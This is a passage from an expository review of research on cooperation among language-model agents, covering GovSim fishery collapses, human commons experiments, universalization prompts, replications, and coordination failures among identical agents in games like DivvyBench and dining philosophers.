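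But the newcomer was ignorant as well as greedy. It had not seen the first three months and, according to its instructions, knew little about the village's traditions. A considerate newcomer who knew as little might also have taken too much in its first month, but GovSim did not include one for comparison.

### People with a fishery to themselves

A clean way to test whether overfishing requires distrust is to remove the other fishers. In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (Moxnes, 1998), 83 participants, most of them from the Norwegian fisheries sector, managed the same simulated fish stock one at a time, each with exclusive rights to the fish. Nobody else could catch the fish that a participant left in the water, so the usual explanation for overfishing did not apply.

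The participants still overinvested: on average, their fishing capacity was 60 percent larger than it should have been, and they reduced the stock to 15 percent below its best level. Moxnes attributes this to misperception of feedback, which roughly means that people misjudge how their decisions will come back to affect them as the system changes. He notes that the excess capacity and tough quotas in the experiment resemble those in real fisheries in Norway and elsewhere over the preceding decades. Some of what looks like a tragedy of the commons may therefore be a mistake that a sole owner would also make.

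Moxnes's experiment is only partly comparable to GovSim. His participants damaged their own prospects but did not wipe out the fish in a month, and they had to decide how much to invest as well as how much to catch. A GovSim agent faces simpler arithmetic, and its instructions state the regrowth rule. If anything, this makes the 2024 collapses look more like elementary errors than like the subtle ones Moxnes found. His experiment does establish that experienced, self-interested people can overuse a resource when they have nobody to compete with.

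Other people's presence can make matters worse. In Janssen (2016), *Social Dilemmas are Only Part of the Story to Explain Overharvesting*, participants harvested a regrowing resource in real time for money, first alone and then with a partner, sharing a resource twice as large. Most people were far from the best strategy even when alone. Their performance was related both to how well they understood the instructions and to their social orientation. Participants whom Janssen classed as cooperators let the resource grow even when they were its only user.

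That last finding makes it harder to infer motives from harvests, because a cooperative person's restraint may be partly a habit that appears whether or not it helps anyone. In pairs, people overharvested more, especially if they were selfish and had a poor understanding of the instructions, which suggests that skill and disposition can both be part of the explanation. Janssen concludes that a social dilemma explains only part of the overharvesting.

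Larger groups of people have trouble too. In *Behavioural patterns behind the demise of the commons across different cultures* (2020), 16 Chinese and 15 Spanish groups harvested a virtual forest, and only one group from each country settled at the forest's maximum sustainable yield. The rest cut too much, and about half had passed or were approaching the point where the forest could not recover. A statistical analysis of their choices identified three common behaviours, and in two of them players showed so much inertia that they barely responded to the state of the forest. A player who repeats last round's harvest out of habit may look greedy once the trees thin out, even though the player hasn't changed. The GovSim models were therefore not unusual in failing to adjust to a shrinking stock.

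### Newer models

Models have improved since 2024. When van Erven et al. (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, repeated the GovSim experiments, newer models depended less on being told the limit explicitly. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran a larger test of recent models, with eight models from four companies in a modified GovSim fishery.

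The main change is that fishers can starve. Each needs 7 tons a round, from its catch or its savings, and any fisher that falls short is permanently eliminated. With a constant capacity of 100 tons, the lake can supply 50 tons a round, while the five fishers need only 35. Taking 7 to 10 tons each is always safe. In this version, all five fishers were alive at the end of the twelfth round in 52.5 percent of runs. At least one was alive in 72.5 percent, so in a fifth of runs the lake lasted but one or more fishers starved.

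Those figures come from agents that could talk but could not make rules. In a second condition, which Rehm calls governed, agents could also propose laws as short computer programs and vote on them, and were subject to the ones that passed. The table lists the two conditions separately. Each percentage is based on only five runs.

| Model | All five alive, no laws | At least one alive, no laws | All five alive, with laws |
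|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The two models that scored zero without laws failed in opposite ways. Haiku 4.5's groups took more than 50 tons in every round and lasted 2.6 rounds on average. Mistral Large 3's groups never took more than 50, so their lake refilled completely each time, yet on average only 1.6 of the five fishers were left at the end. There was always enough fish to meet every request, so the fishers who starved must have asked for too little. A score that records only whether everyone survived would be the same for both models, although one overfished and the other fished too little.

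Even GPT-5.4 Mini's perfect score does not clearly show foresight. In every run, its groups caught exactly 70 percent of what the lake could have supplied, shared equally. Groups would get the same result if every fisher took 7 tons each round, the minimum stated in the rules, and an agent could do this without working out how fish regrow.

Such a habit is dangerous in Rehm's second fishery, where capacity declines to 65 tons and the lake eventually supplies only 32.5 of the 35 tons the agents need each round. All five can still survive, but only if they save part of the early surplus. GPT-5.4 Mini's groups took about 35 tons a round here as well, and every run ended after eight rounds. Across all eight models, everyone survived in 5 percent of runs, with or without laws. This fishery is a more demanding test of foresight than the original GovSim because a sustainable catch in the first round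 is no longer enough.

When recent models overfish and the stock collapses, the cause is many moderate excesses that add up. In Rehm's experiment, at most 1.08 percent of individual harvests exceeded the entire group's sustainable share. It is hard to tell from moderate excesses alone whether they reflect greed or error.

Haiku 4.5's improvement from 0 to 80 percent shows the model could sustain the fishery under some conditions. The laws may have worked because a cap on everyone's catch removes the fear of being the only one to hold back. But writing a law also makes an agent think about the stock, and the lawmaking instructions included a reminder that overfishing reduces the stock. It is therefore unclear whether Haiku's fishers had lacked trust or attention. Across all models, the gain from laws, from 52.5 to 75.0 percent, was no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrected for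 the number of comparisons.

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, tested a looser form of government in which candidates proposed harvesting policies and the group elected one of them, but each agent remained free to catch what it liked. The stock multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3 each round instead of always doubling. If the factor is ρ, the group can take a fraction 1 − 1/ρ of the stock without shrinking it, which is two thirds at best and nothing at worst. Agents choose their catch before they know the factor, so they can't calculate exactly how much is sustainable. Elected leadership still increased survival time by 128.6 percent across high-performing models. Part of this increase may be due to motive, since Faulkner and colleagues gave the candidates different degrees of concern for the group,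 and voters most often chose those who wanted to maximise the group's reward.

Rehm also describes agents who found a remedy and declined to use it. In a third fishery, capacity falls to 56 tons, and the lake can then feed only four of the five agents. Without laws, at least one agent starved in every group. With laws, agents often proposed removing members but then voted the proposals down. Across all three fisheries, laws whose preview named the agents to be removed passed 1.6 percent of the time. In a controlled replay of one such law, approval was 8.3 percent when the preview named the victim and 54.7 percent when the removal was deferred and the ballot named nobody. Most voters in the deferred case had noticed the removal, since two thirds mentioned it in their written reasons.

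This is unwillingness, but only part of it is selfish. When a law would have removed two or more agents, those on the list supported it 6 percent of the time. Those who would have stayed supported it only 18 percent of the time, though purely selfish agents in their position should have voted for it. Their reluctance to expel others doomed the fishery just as greed would have. The unwillingness also depended heavily on the prompt. In a separate test under the same scarcity, agents accepted their own removal on 91 percent of ballots after a note about duty to the community and on 2.5 percent after a note about self-interest.

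Most of Rehm's models are small or mid-sized. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* includes GPT-5 and the reasoning model o3, and both preserved a shared pool in all five runs when four equal agents managed it. So did GPT-4o-mini, whose fishers took 20 tons each when Curvo and colleagues reran GovSim. The results probably differ partly because agents in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* also earn a share of whatever they leave in the pool. Taking 3 dollars earns an agent 1 point but lowers every agent's score by 0.75, including its own, for a net gain of 0.25. The temptation to take more is much weaker than in GovSim, where an agent gets nothing for the fish it leaves until a later month.

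The same study then made one of the four agents a king, who chose last and could take everything that remained. GPT-5's groups now failed in all five runs, after 3.8 rounds on average. Across the models in the study, pools collapsed sooner when the most powerful agent took a larger share. But greed did not serve the GPT-5 kings well, since the whole group, king included, earned 185 points on average, less than the roughly 231 that a single GPT-5 agent had earned in the game between equals. In the examples from runs that GPT-4o and o3 completed, the king was hardly more generous, but he took little until the last round and only then took a large share.

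## Asking what would happen if everyone did it

The reminder that kept GovSim groups going for four more months comes from a theory of moral judgement called universalization, in which people judge an action by asking what would happen if everyone did it. Piatti and colleagues hoped this idea would help agents see the effects of their catches over time. But the reminder also contained a number that most of the agents had failed to work out, so it is unclear whether they needed the moral argument or only the number.

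### From Kant's question to a fishing hook

In the 1780s the philosopher Immanuel Kant made a test of this kind central to ethics. Under his categorical imperative, people should act only on principles they could want everyone to act on. In *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, Le Pargneux (2025) groups universalization with two other ways of working out what people would agree to: imagining a negotiation, and asking what "we" should do together. All three can replace an actual discussion, which is useful at the GovSim lake because the fishers choose their first catch before they talk.

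Taken literally, asking what would happen if everyone did something would rule out acceptable choices. If everyone became a dentist, society would collapse, but there is nothing wrong with being a dentist. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) therefore propose that people actually ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. Everyone is already free to become a dentist, and this does no harm because most people don't want to.

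Levine and colleagues tested this on threshold problems, in which an action does no harm if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do. In one story, twenty vacationers fish in a lake and can use a powerful new hook. The fish will be fine if fewer than three people use it and will die out if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will, so his choice won't affect anyone else's catch. When none of the others wanted the hook, 76 percent of participants found it acceptable for John to use it. When all the others wanted it but were holding back, only 44 percent found it acceptable.

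The participants might have inferred from the others' restraint that there was a norm against the hook. In a second experiment, all the vacationers held back in both conditions out of commitment to traditional fishing, and the only difference was whether widespread use of the hook would harm the fish. Using the hook was acceptable to 93 percent of participants when widespread use would be harmless, and to 51 percent when it would be harmful.

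Levine and colleagues express the idea as an equation. Let U(n) be how well things go for the group when n people do something, and let m be the number who would do it if they felt free to. The probability that someone judges the action acceptable is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(m)) + β)).

If the outcome would be worse with all m people acting than with none, U(0) − U(m) is positive, and a larger difference makes P smaller. The constant τ sets how strongly this difference affects the judgement, and β sets how strict the person is when the two outcomes are about equally good.

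The equation combines skill and disposition. Estimating m and U takes skill, while τ is closer to disposition, since someone with τ at zero doesn't care about the answer. A fisher with a high τ and a mistaken idea of U could sincerely approve of a catch that empties the lake. Levine and colleagues told participants how many people wanted the hook and where the harm began, so their experiments show what people do with those facts but not whether they would have found them unaided.

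Some philosophers in Kant's tradition apply a narrower test, and condemn an action only if it would defeat its own purpose once everyone did it. To check whether ordinary judgements work that way, Levine and colleagues described a case in which John runs a tour boat and could raise his profits by using a new motor oil. If all the fishermen used the oil too, it would kill the fish, but John's tours would be unaffected. Fewer participants still found it acceptable for John to use the oil when the fishermen also wanted it (42 percent) than when they did not (71 percent), so people seem to consider how everyone would fare if the action became common.

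Many people do not universalize, however. In a further experiment that varied the number of people who wanted the hook, 55 percent of participants always approved of John's using it and 18 percent never did. Only the remaining 27 percent changed their answers with the number, and their approval fell most sharply around the point where the harm began. These figures exclude the half of the original participants who failed questions about the story.

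In the GovSim lake, unlike John's, one fisher's overfishing does harm even if nobody copies him. If he takes 20 tons while the other four take 10 each, next month's stock falls to 80 tons. An agent that could predict this would not need to imagine everyone doing the same.

### The sentence in the agents' memory

Piatti and colleagues added one sentence to each agent's memory, the part of the prompt that otherwise lists past catches and conversations. In the fishery it begins "Given the current situation" and continues "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population will shrink next month". It states a consequence and leaves the agent to decide what to do. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes this as prompting models to ask the Kantian question, but the sentence contains no question or moral language.

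The prompt appendix is inconsistent about F. Its captions define F as the group's sustainability threshold, which is 50 tons for a full lake. But a warning about each agent taking more than 50 tons would be nearly useless, because the lake also shrinks if each takes 11. The examples for the other scenarios use 10, which is one agent's share. The pasture example equates F flocks with 10 hectares of grass, and a flock eats one hectare, so F is 10. The river example warns each factory owner against making more than 10 widgets.

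The catches also suggest that F was one agent's share. With the added sentence, GPT-4-turbo's fishers caught exactly 120 tons each in all five runs, an average of 10 a month. (This model is labeled GPT-4 in the published table, but its improvement is calculated from GPT-4-turbo's earlier scores.) If F was an individual share, the agents had almost no arithmetic left to do. Their answer would also have stayed up to date, since F is recalculated from the current stock and would drop to 8 tons if the lake held 80.

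Besides adding four months of survival, the sentence gave each agent an average of 29 more units of the resource and raised efficiency by 24 percentage points. The last two figures measure the same improvement, because 29 units are 24 percent of the 120 each agent could have gained. The averages leave out the GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo fisheries, which already lasted all year. Piatti and colleagues did not run Claude-3 Opus with the sentence because of the cost.

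Calculated from the published scores, the benefit was about 6 extra months in the fishery, 4 in the pasture and 3 at the river. Llama-3-70B's groups went from lasting one month to lasting twelve in every run at both the lake and the river, but still exhausted the pasture in the first month every time. When asked, this model could usually calculate the pasture's limit, but it never chose a sustainable number of flocks. Here it had apparently been given the limit and still overgrazed. Equality among its shepherds fell from 92 to 67, so perhaps some of them held back while others took the grass they left. The pasture sentence is also clumsily worded and may have confused the model.

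The sentence had the opposite effect on GPT-4o's fishers, raising their catch from about 71 tons each over the year to 117. They had preserved the lake without it, but had been too cautious. An appeal to conscience would normally make people take less, but the increase is easy to explain if the fishers hadn't known how much they could safely take. Universalization could also justify the larger catch, since the lake is safe if everyone takes 10 tons, but only for an agent that knows this.

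### A replication of the fishery

Curvo and colleagues repeated the fishery experiment with and without the sentence. They ran each model only three times in each condition because computing time was limited. The table compares average survival in months in the two studies.

| Model | Piatti, without | Piatti, with | Curvo, without | Curvo, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
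| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | not tested | not tested | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | not tested | not tested | 1.0 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | not tested | not tested | 12.0 | 12.0 |

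The two studies broadly agree. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Llama-3 models went from collapsing early to lasting the full year in every run by Curvo and colleagues, while the two Llama-2 models did not improve. The catches that Curvo and colleagues report for failed groups are less reliable. Llama-2-7B's fishers reportedly averaged 30 tons each in one month, which would take 150 tons from a lake that holds 100.

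GPT-4o-mini's fishers shared the catch perfectly equally with or without the sentence. They emptied the lake at 20 tons each without it, and each caught 120 tons over the year when it was included. The model may have been dividing the fish fairly in both cases, and the sentence may have changed the amount it divided from 100 tons to 50. This is an inference from the catches, and Curvo and colleagues did not test it.

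There is some evidence for it. In some mixed groups, a lone GPT-4o-mini fisher took 20 tons while its four neighbours took 10 each, which left 40 tons in the lake. The lone fisher could have had up to 60, so it must have asked for 20.

The even split did not hold when Curvo and colleagues translated the instructions into Japanese. They reasoned that a language associated with a collectivist culture might make the agents more cooperative. Survival changed little, with DeepSeek-V3 lasting 12 months, GPT-4o 11 and GPT-4o-mini 1, but GPT-4o-mini's equality fell from 100 to 54. Any settled intention the model had to share equally did not carry over into Japanese.

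### The number and the principle

Silverio and colleagues (2026) also replicated GovSim, in *Reproducibility Study*, and tried to find out which part of the sentence mattered. The sentence helped their models too, but they attribute most of the gain to the number and little to the principle of universalization. They also tried prompts based on other kinds of social reasoning. Prompts with explicit numbers consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones.

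This supports the view that the agents lacked the sustainable catch calculation more than they lacked goodwill. Knowing that 10 tons each is sustainable helps a fisher who wants the fish to last, whether for everyone's benefit or just for its own future income, but is of no use to one who cares only about this month's income. The improvement is therefore evidence against short-sighted greed, but it doesn't show whether the agents were considerate or were selfish and patient.

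It also weakens the claim that moral reasoning saved the lake. If asking about everyone had been enough, abstract prompts should have done nearly as well, because an agent that seriously asked what would happen if everyone took 20 tons would need only one multiplication to see the problem. Abstract appeals apparently did not get many of the models to do that multiplication.

Universalization may still have contributed to the improvement. Levine and colleagues' participants also needed to know where the harm began, so the reasoning needs a number, even though the number could also substitute for it. A model might use the number to work out what would happen if everyone did the same. But the evidence no longer supports crediting the whole improvement to that reasoning.

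Newer models seem to need less help with the calculation, according to tests by van Erven and colleagues. The tests used universalization prompts at several levels of abstraction, along with the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea of choosing rules without knowing one's own position in society. Models trained specifically for reasoning also did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Such training is meant to improve problem-solving, not generosity, so this too suggests that a lack of skill was limiting cooperation. Silverio and colleagues likewise found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model, could sustain the resource.

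But the number may have worked as an instruction. A model trained to follow prompts might take 10 tons because "10 tons" appeared beside a warning, without having gained any foresight or concern for the others.

Or the agents may have taken the number for a norm. Their memories include what the group has agreed, and one sample memory in GovSim's appendix describes an agreed limit of 10 tons per person. If their memories also include a sentence about "everyone" and 10 tons, they could mistake it for another agreement. This would help a fisher who distrusts the others, because a norm gives him some reason to think they will limit their catch.

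Giving agents a misleading number in the sentence, such as 15 tons, would help separate these explanations. Five catches of 15 tons would leave 25 tons, which would double to only 50. An agent that checked the number against the rules would notice this and take less, while an agent that was following an instruction or a norm would take 15 tons. Without such a test, the results show that many models could cooperate once they had the right number, but not that they understood why it was right.

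### Rubbish instead of fish

Curvo and colleagues also replaced the lake with a shared house in which rubbish piles up. The agents decide how much rubbish to take out, which takes time and effort, and the house becomes unliveable if the rubbish reaches 100 units. The researchers describe the two versions as mathematically equivalent. None of the agents were given the added sentence, yet five of the eight models that had emptied the lake kept the house liveable for twelve months in every run. These five included GPT-4o-mini and Llama-2-13B, which the sentence had not helped at the lake.

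This is hard to explain as simple selfishness. A selfish fisher takes too many fish and a selfish housemate takes out too little rubbish, so selfish agents should have failed in both versions. Qwen2.5-0.5B did fail in both, and its house became unliveable at once. But it is a tiny model, with half a billion parameters, and may well have misunderstood both tasks.

Curvo and colleagues suggest loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to achieve a gain. A more mundane possibility is that large amounts are dangerous at the lake and harmless in the house, so the same careless habit would look like greed in one version and public spirit in the other. For example, five agents that answer "20" whatever the question would catch all 100 tons of fish and destroy the fishery. In the house, they could clear 100 units of rubbish and waste only their own effort.

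That explanation doesn't fit every group. In one month of a DeepSeek-V3 run, the agents each removed between 7 and 14 units, although they had agreed on at least 15. Several acknowledged the shortfall and promised to do better. They then lowered the target to 12 and planned to take turns removing an extra 5. These agents erred towards removing too little, but the house still survived. In the lake scenario, agents never discussed taking turns, a difference that Curvo and colleagues attribute to the way people commonly share household chores.

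The weaker models' success with rubbish is therefore little evidence that they understood the problem. A better test would make it harmful to remove too much as well as too little, so that habitually naming large numbers would no longer be safe.

### One over-harvester among four

In another experiment, Curvo and colleagues returned to the lake, again without the added sentence, and put GPT-4o-mini in groups with stronger models.

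| Group | Runs lasting 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | All | 12.0 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | None | 3.7 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | One in three | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | None | 1.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | None | 1.3 |

Luke, a lone GPT-4o-mini fisher, overfished in the first month and cut back after the others had spoken to him. In one conversation, a DeepSeek-V3 fisher warned that they could deplete the lake if they all increased their catches, and suggested 10 tons each. Luke replied that he now realised what would happen if everyone did as he had, and offered to take 10 tons if the others did the same. The agents came up with this universalization argument themselves. But Luke received the argument, the number and a proposed agreement in the same message, so the exchange does not show which of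 them changed his mind. A model that tends to go along with the majority might have given the same reply.

Luke's remark about hoping to get ahead came in the same reply, just after his neighbour had said he understood the wish to maximise income. In another conversation, the neighbour asked Luke for his reason and mentioned keeping the lake sustainable while earning a good income. Luke replied that 20 tons had seemed a good balance between his own catch and leaving enough for everyone. The model and the catch were the same in both conversations, but each explanation echoed the neighbour's wording.

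The stronger agents also made mistakes. After Luke's first catch, the lake would refill only to 80 tons, so the sustainable share had fallen from 10 tons to 8. But a DeepSeek-V3 fisher argued that catches of 10 tons would leave 50, which would double to 100, and the group agreed. They took 46 tons the next month, which was still too much. This model's groups eventually recovered because the stronger agents lowered their catches when the lake was in danger.

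The GPT-4-turbo groups may have collapsed, even though their over-harvester had stopped over-harvesting, because they failed to lower the limit. If a group takes 60 tons in the first month and keeps trying to take 50 after that, the lake is empty in the fourth month. The actual groups lasted 3.7 months on average. Curvo and colleagues do not give this explanation, but it fits the survival times even if no one was greedy after the first month.

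When more agents over-harvested, fewer fish were left to save by the time the agents could talk. If two fishers took 20 tons and three took 10, the remaining 30 tons would double to 60, and the sustainable share in the second month would be only 6 tons each. If three took 20 and two took 10, the share would be 4 tons. A fisher that had taken 20 tons and was then persuaded by the discussion would have to cut its catch by four fifths. The sentence that Piatti and colleagues added avoids this problem because the agents receive it before they first fish.

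## Identical agents that get in each other's way

Agents that share a goal can still interfere with one another's work, especially when they are copies of one model and think alike. This happened when a team of Anthropic's Claude agents was writing a C compiler. The agents worked well in parallel while each could pick a different failing test to fix. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single large task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' changes. According to InfoQ (2026), Nicholas Carlini, who ran the project, gave the agents an existing compiler, GCC, to check their work against. He also put agents on separate projects when they were likely to hit the same bug. These remedies changed what each agent worked on without changing its motives.

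### Light balls and heavy balls

Yuan and colleagues, in *Theory of Scene*, built a test called DivvyBench that reduces this problem to one repeated choice. Two robots, each controlled by a copy of the same language model, must collect eight coloured balls from a table within ten steps. At each step, both robots simultaneously reach for a ball, without exchanging messages. The team gets a light ball if exactly one robot reaches for it. If both do, they collide and get nothing. A heavy ball takes both robots to lift. Each run has only light balls, only heavy ones, or four of each. Two other versions replace the balls with areas for drones to survey or places in a home to search.

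The robots' prompts differ only in calling one the Leader and the other the Follower. The robots succeed or fail as a team, so this is a common-payoff game and selfishness cannot explain their collisions.

The main experiments used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba. Plain agents, which reason about the scene and take the action that seems most useful, finished 96.7 percent of the heavy runs but only 40.7 percent of the light ones. A single robot would finish every light run, since it would need only eight steps and have nothing to collide with, so adding a willing and equally able partner lowered the completion rate.

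Some collisions are unavoidable if both robots choose from the same probability distribution. Let p_k be the probability that a robot reaches for ball k. The robots choose independently, so both reach for ball k with probability p_k², and the probability that they reach for the same ball, whichever it is, is

C = p_1² + p_2² + … + p_8².

Now write each p_k as 1/8 + d_k. The eight probabilities add up to 1, so the eight d's add up to 0, and the sum simplifies to

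C = 1/8 + d_1² + d_2² + … + d_8².

This is smallest when every d is 0, meaning every ball is equally likely. The robots therefore collide with probability at least 1/8, so they pick different balls with probability at most 7/8.

A perfect light run takes four steps, with two balls collected at each. The best possible chances of avoiding a collision are 7/8, 5/6, 3/4 and 1/2 when eight, six, four and two balls are left, so the chance of a perfect run is at most their product, 0.27. A better model or prompt can't raise this limit as long as both robots draw from the same distribution.

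But the limit applies to perfect runs, and ten steps leave room for six collisions. Two robots that picked light balls uniformly at random would finish about 98 percent of runs in time. The plain agents did much worse because they tended to favour the same ball, and after a collision they often made the same new choice and collided again. At temperature zero, a setting that removes nearly all randomness from a model's choices, they never finished a light run on the table.

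Raising the temperature spreads the robots' choices and lowers C, which helps with light balls. With heavy balls, however, C is the probability of success, so lowering it hurts. Robots choosing uniformly at random would need 36 steps on average to lift eight heavy balls. Yuan and colleagues found that higher temperatures lowered success in heavy runs.

The robots should therefore choose heavy balls predictably, for example by taking the first one on the list until none remain, and then choose light balls at random. With this rule they would finish about 95 percent of mixed runs in time, although Yuan and colleagues did not test it. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) make the general point that identical agents need an asymmetry to coordinate, and that it can come from their surroundings or from the procedure they follow.

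### Predicting a copy of oneself

Partner modelling had mixed results as a remedy when Yuan and colleagues tested it. Their agents compared their earlier predictions with what the partner had done, predicted its next choice and picked the best response. Success rose to 72.7 percent in light runs but fell to 86.7 percent in heavy runs, below the rate for agents that made no predictions.

Predicting the partner's choice can fail because the partner is making predictions too. If the Leader expects the Follower to reach for the red ball, it reaches for the blue one. The Follower reasons identically, expects the Leader to take red, and also reaches for blue. If one of them anticipates this and switches again, so does the other. With heavy balls, several may seem equally good. An agent that simulates its copy then finds only that the copy is undecided too, and each picks a ball at random, independently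 of the other.

The predictions were right more than 90 percent of the time in heavy runs, where plain agents already did well, but only about 30 percent of the time in light runs. Seeing the partner's past choices didn't improve accuracy in light runs, which was 34.3 percent on the first step and 30.5 percent afterwards.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that telling agents their partner is a copy can make matters worse. In their two-player game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which. She can signal by switching a lamp on or leaving it off, which loses no points, or she can give up 5 points to remove the wall. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Either player can also stop the game for a small reward. The lamp is useful only if both players attach the same meaning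 to it, and they can't agree on one beforehand. If Bob reads the lamp correctly with probability q, signalling yields 10q − 10(1 − q) points on average, which beats the safe 5 points from removing the wall only when q is above three quarters.

When GPT-5.2 played Alice, it removed the wall about 75 percent of the time. When its prompt added that an identical instance was playing Bob, it removed the wall only about 5 percent of the time. The rest of the time, it turned the lamp on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. It behaved as though the copies shared a code, but it had no consistent code. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used a lit lamp to mean a cat, so it could coordinate with copies of itself but coordinated poorly with other models.

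Newer models have not clearly overcome the problem. In the original version of the game, Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low reasoning effort and removed it 74 percent of the time at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol, a more capable model than GPT-5.2, removed it at most 11 percent of the time. Hayler and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was poor modelling of the partner or a failure to notice that no code existed. Both are failures of skill, since the players share every gain and loss.

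A rule against relying on arbitrary conventions made GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, remove the wall every time. The rule backfired in a ten-round version, where players have time to establish a code. Pairs of Grok agents scored about 96 points out of 100 without the rule, but with it they kept giving up points for certainty and scored 50. Copies can sometimes coordinate without such help. In a game where two agents meet in a narrow tunnel and one must let the other pass, Grok's pairs never failed and GPT-5.2's failed in 2 percent of runs, possibly because they had several turns to coordinate.

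Thinking about the others can also work well, according to *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026). *DPBench* uses a classic computer science puzzle in which five diners sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If everyone picks up the left fork at once, nobody can eat. Copies of the same model, acting simultaneously without messages, got stuck in 25 to 90 percent of runs, depending on the model, compared with 13 percent for diners acting at random.

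Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst, at 90 percent. A prompt to reason about what the other diners would do cut this to 5 percent, so prediction can sometimes lead identical agents to act differently. The forks may be an easier case than the balls, because one diner hanging back is enough to prevent deadlock. Having even-numbered diners reach right first and odd-numbered diners reach left first eliminated deadlock, as did three rounds of messages before each move. One round barely helped, perhaps because the diners all announced their plans at once and couldn't revise them.

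### Deriving one division of labour

Yuan and colleagues propose that agents stop predicting each other and work out who should do what from facts they can all see. They call this method Theory of Scene. Within a single reply, the agent goes through three steps:

1. It reads its role and decides whether the agents are working on the same targets or already have separate parts.
2. It reads what each target requires: all the agents at once, only one of them, or several stages in order.
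3. It derives one division of labour for the whole team and takes its own part.

In one mixed run, both robots began with the red ball, the first heavy ball on the list. Once only light balls were left, the Leader took the first (orange) and the Follower took the second (purple). The table compares success rates in DivvyBench, with 150 runs for each entry in the first three rows.

| Targets | Plain agents | Predicting agents | Scene-reading agents |
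|---|---|---|---|
| Light (one agent each) | 40.7% | 72.7% | 99.3% |
| Heavy (both agents) | 96.7% | 86.7% | 100.0% |
| Mixed | 56.7% | 54.0% | 99.3% |
| Average | 64.7% | 71.1% | 99.6% |

Scene-reading agents still need something to tell them apart. At temperature zero, they finished only 0.7 percent of light runs when their prompts described them identically, 92.7 percent when they were called A0 and A1, and 100 percent when they were called Leader and Follower. The plain agents' failures with the same labels and temperature show that a label does little good unless the agents use it to divide the work.

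Plain agents had apparently done so well with heavy targets by meeting at whichever target was listed first. In another test, the second agent saw the targets in a shuffled order, and plain agents' success fell from 96.7 to 0.7 percent. Scene-reading agents still finished 92 percent of these runs, often by sorting the target names alphabetically.

The method did about as well with three other small or mid-sized models, averaging between 98 and 100 percent, but plain agents' results varied widely. Those using GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, finished 92.7 percent of light runs, so copies of some models collide much less than copies of others. Yuan and colleagues also switched off their main model's thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. A model allowed to reason this way might work out how to divide the work without being given these steps.

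Pairing different models also helped. When Gemma-4-26B, a Google model, controlled the second robot, the predicting agents' average rose from 71.1 to 83.8 percent. This fits earlier work on games in which people do best by avoiding the crowd. According to *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), that work found that groups do well because their members behave differently, not because each member is sophisticated.

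In the cooking game Overcooked, two scene-reading agents delivered an average of 3.67 dishes in 50 steps, compared with 3.09 for predicting agents and 2.41 for plain ones. Prediction itself did little harm here, since predicting agents that also received the instructions about roles and tasks scored almost the same as scene-reading agents after adjusting for difficulty. The recipe already sets the order of the work and the roles assign the stations, so the agents have less to guess.

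### Fishing without talking

GovSim is harder to interpret because its agents' interests partly conflict. Yuan and colleagues ran its three scenarios with five copies of the Qwen model, but left out the group discussions and the universalization sentence. They measured survival as the average share of the twelve months for which the resource lasted, whereas Piatti and colleagues counted the runs in which it lasted all year.

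| Scenario | Plain agents | Predicting agents | Scene-reading agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery | 46.5% | 63.3% | 99.0% |
| Pasture | 21.3% | 19.5% | 72.0% |
| River | 11.7% | 13.7% | 84.5% |
| Average | 26.5% | 32.2% | 85.2% |

Yuan and colleagues attribute the predicting agents' collapses to a self-fulfilling fear. Each agent is rewarded only for its own harvest, so if it expects the others to harvest heavily, it has a reason to harvest first. In the first month at the pasture, predicting agents that asked for far too much did so because they expected the rest to graze heavily. Their requests look greedy but come from pessimism, like the pessimistic fisher's, except that here the other agents are copies of the pessimist.

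Plain agents could make equally large requests for a different reason. Each worked out that half the pasture would grow back and asked for that entire half, which would have been right if it were the only shepherd.

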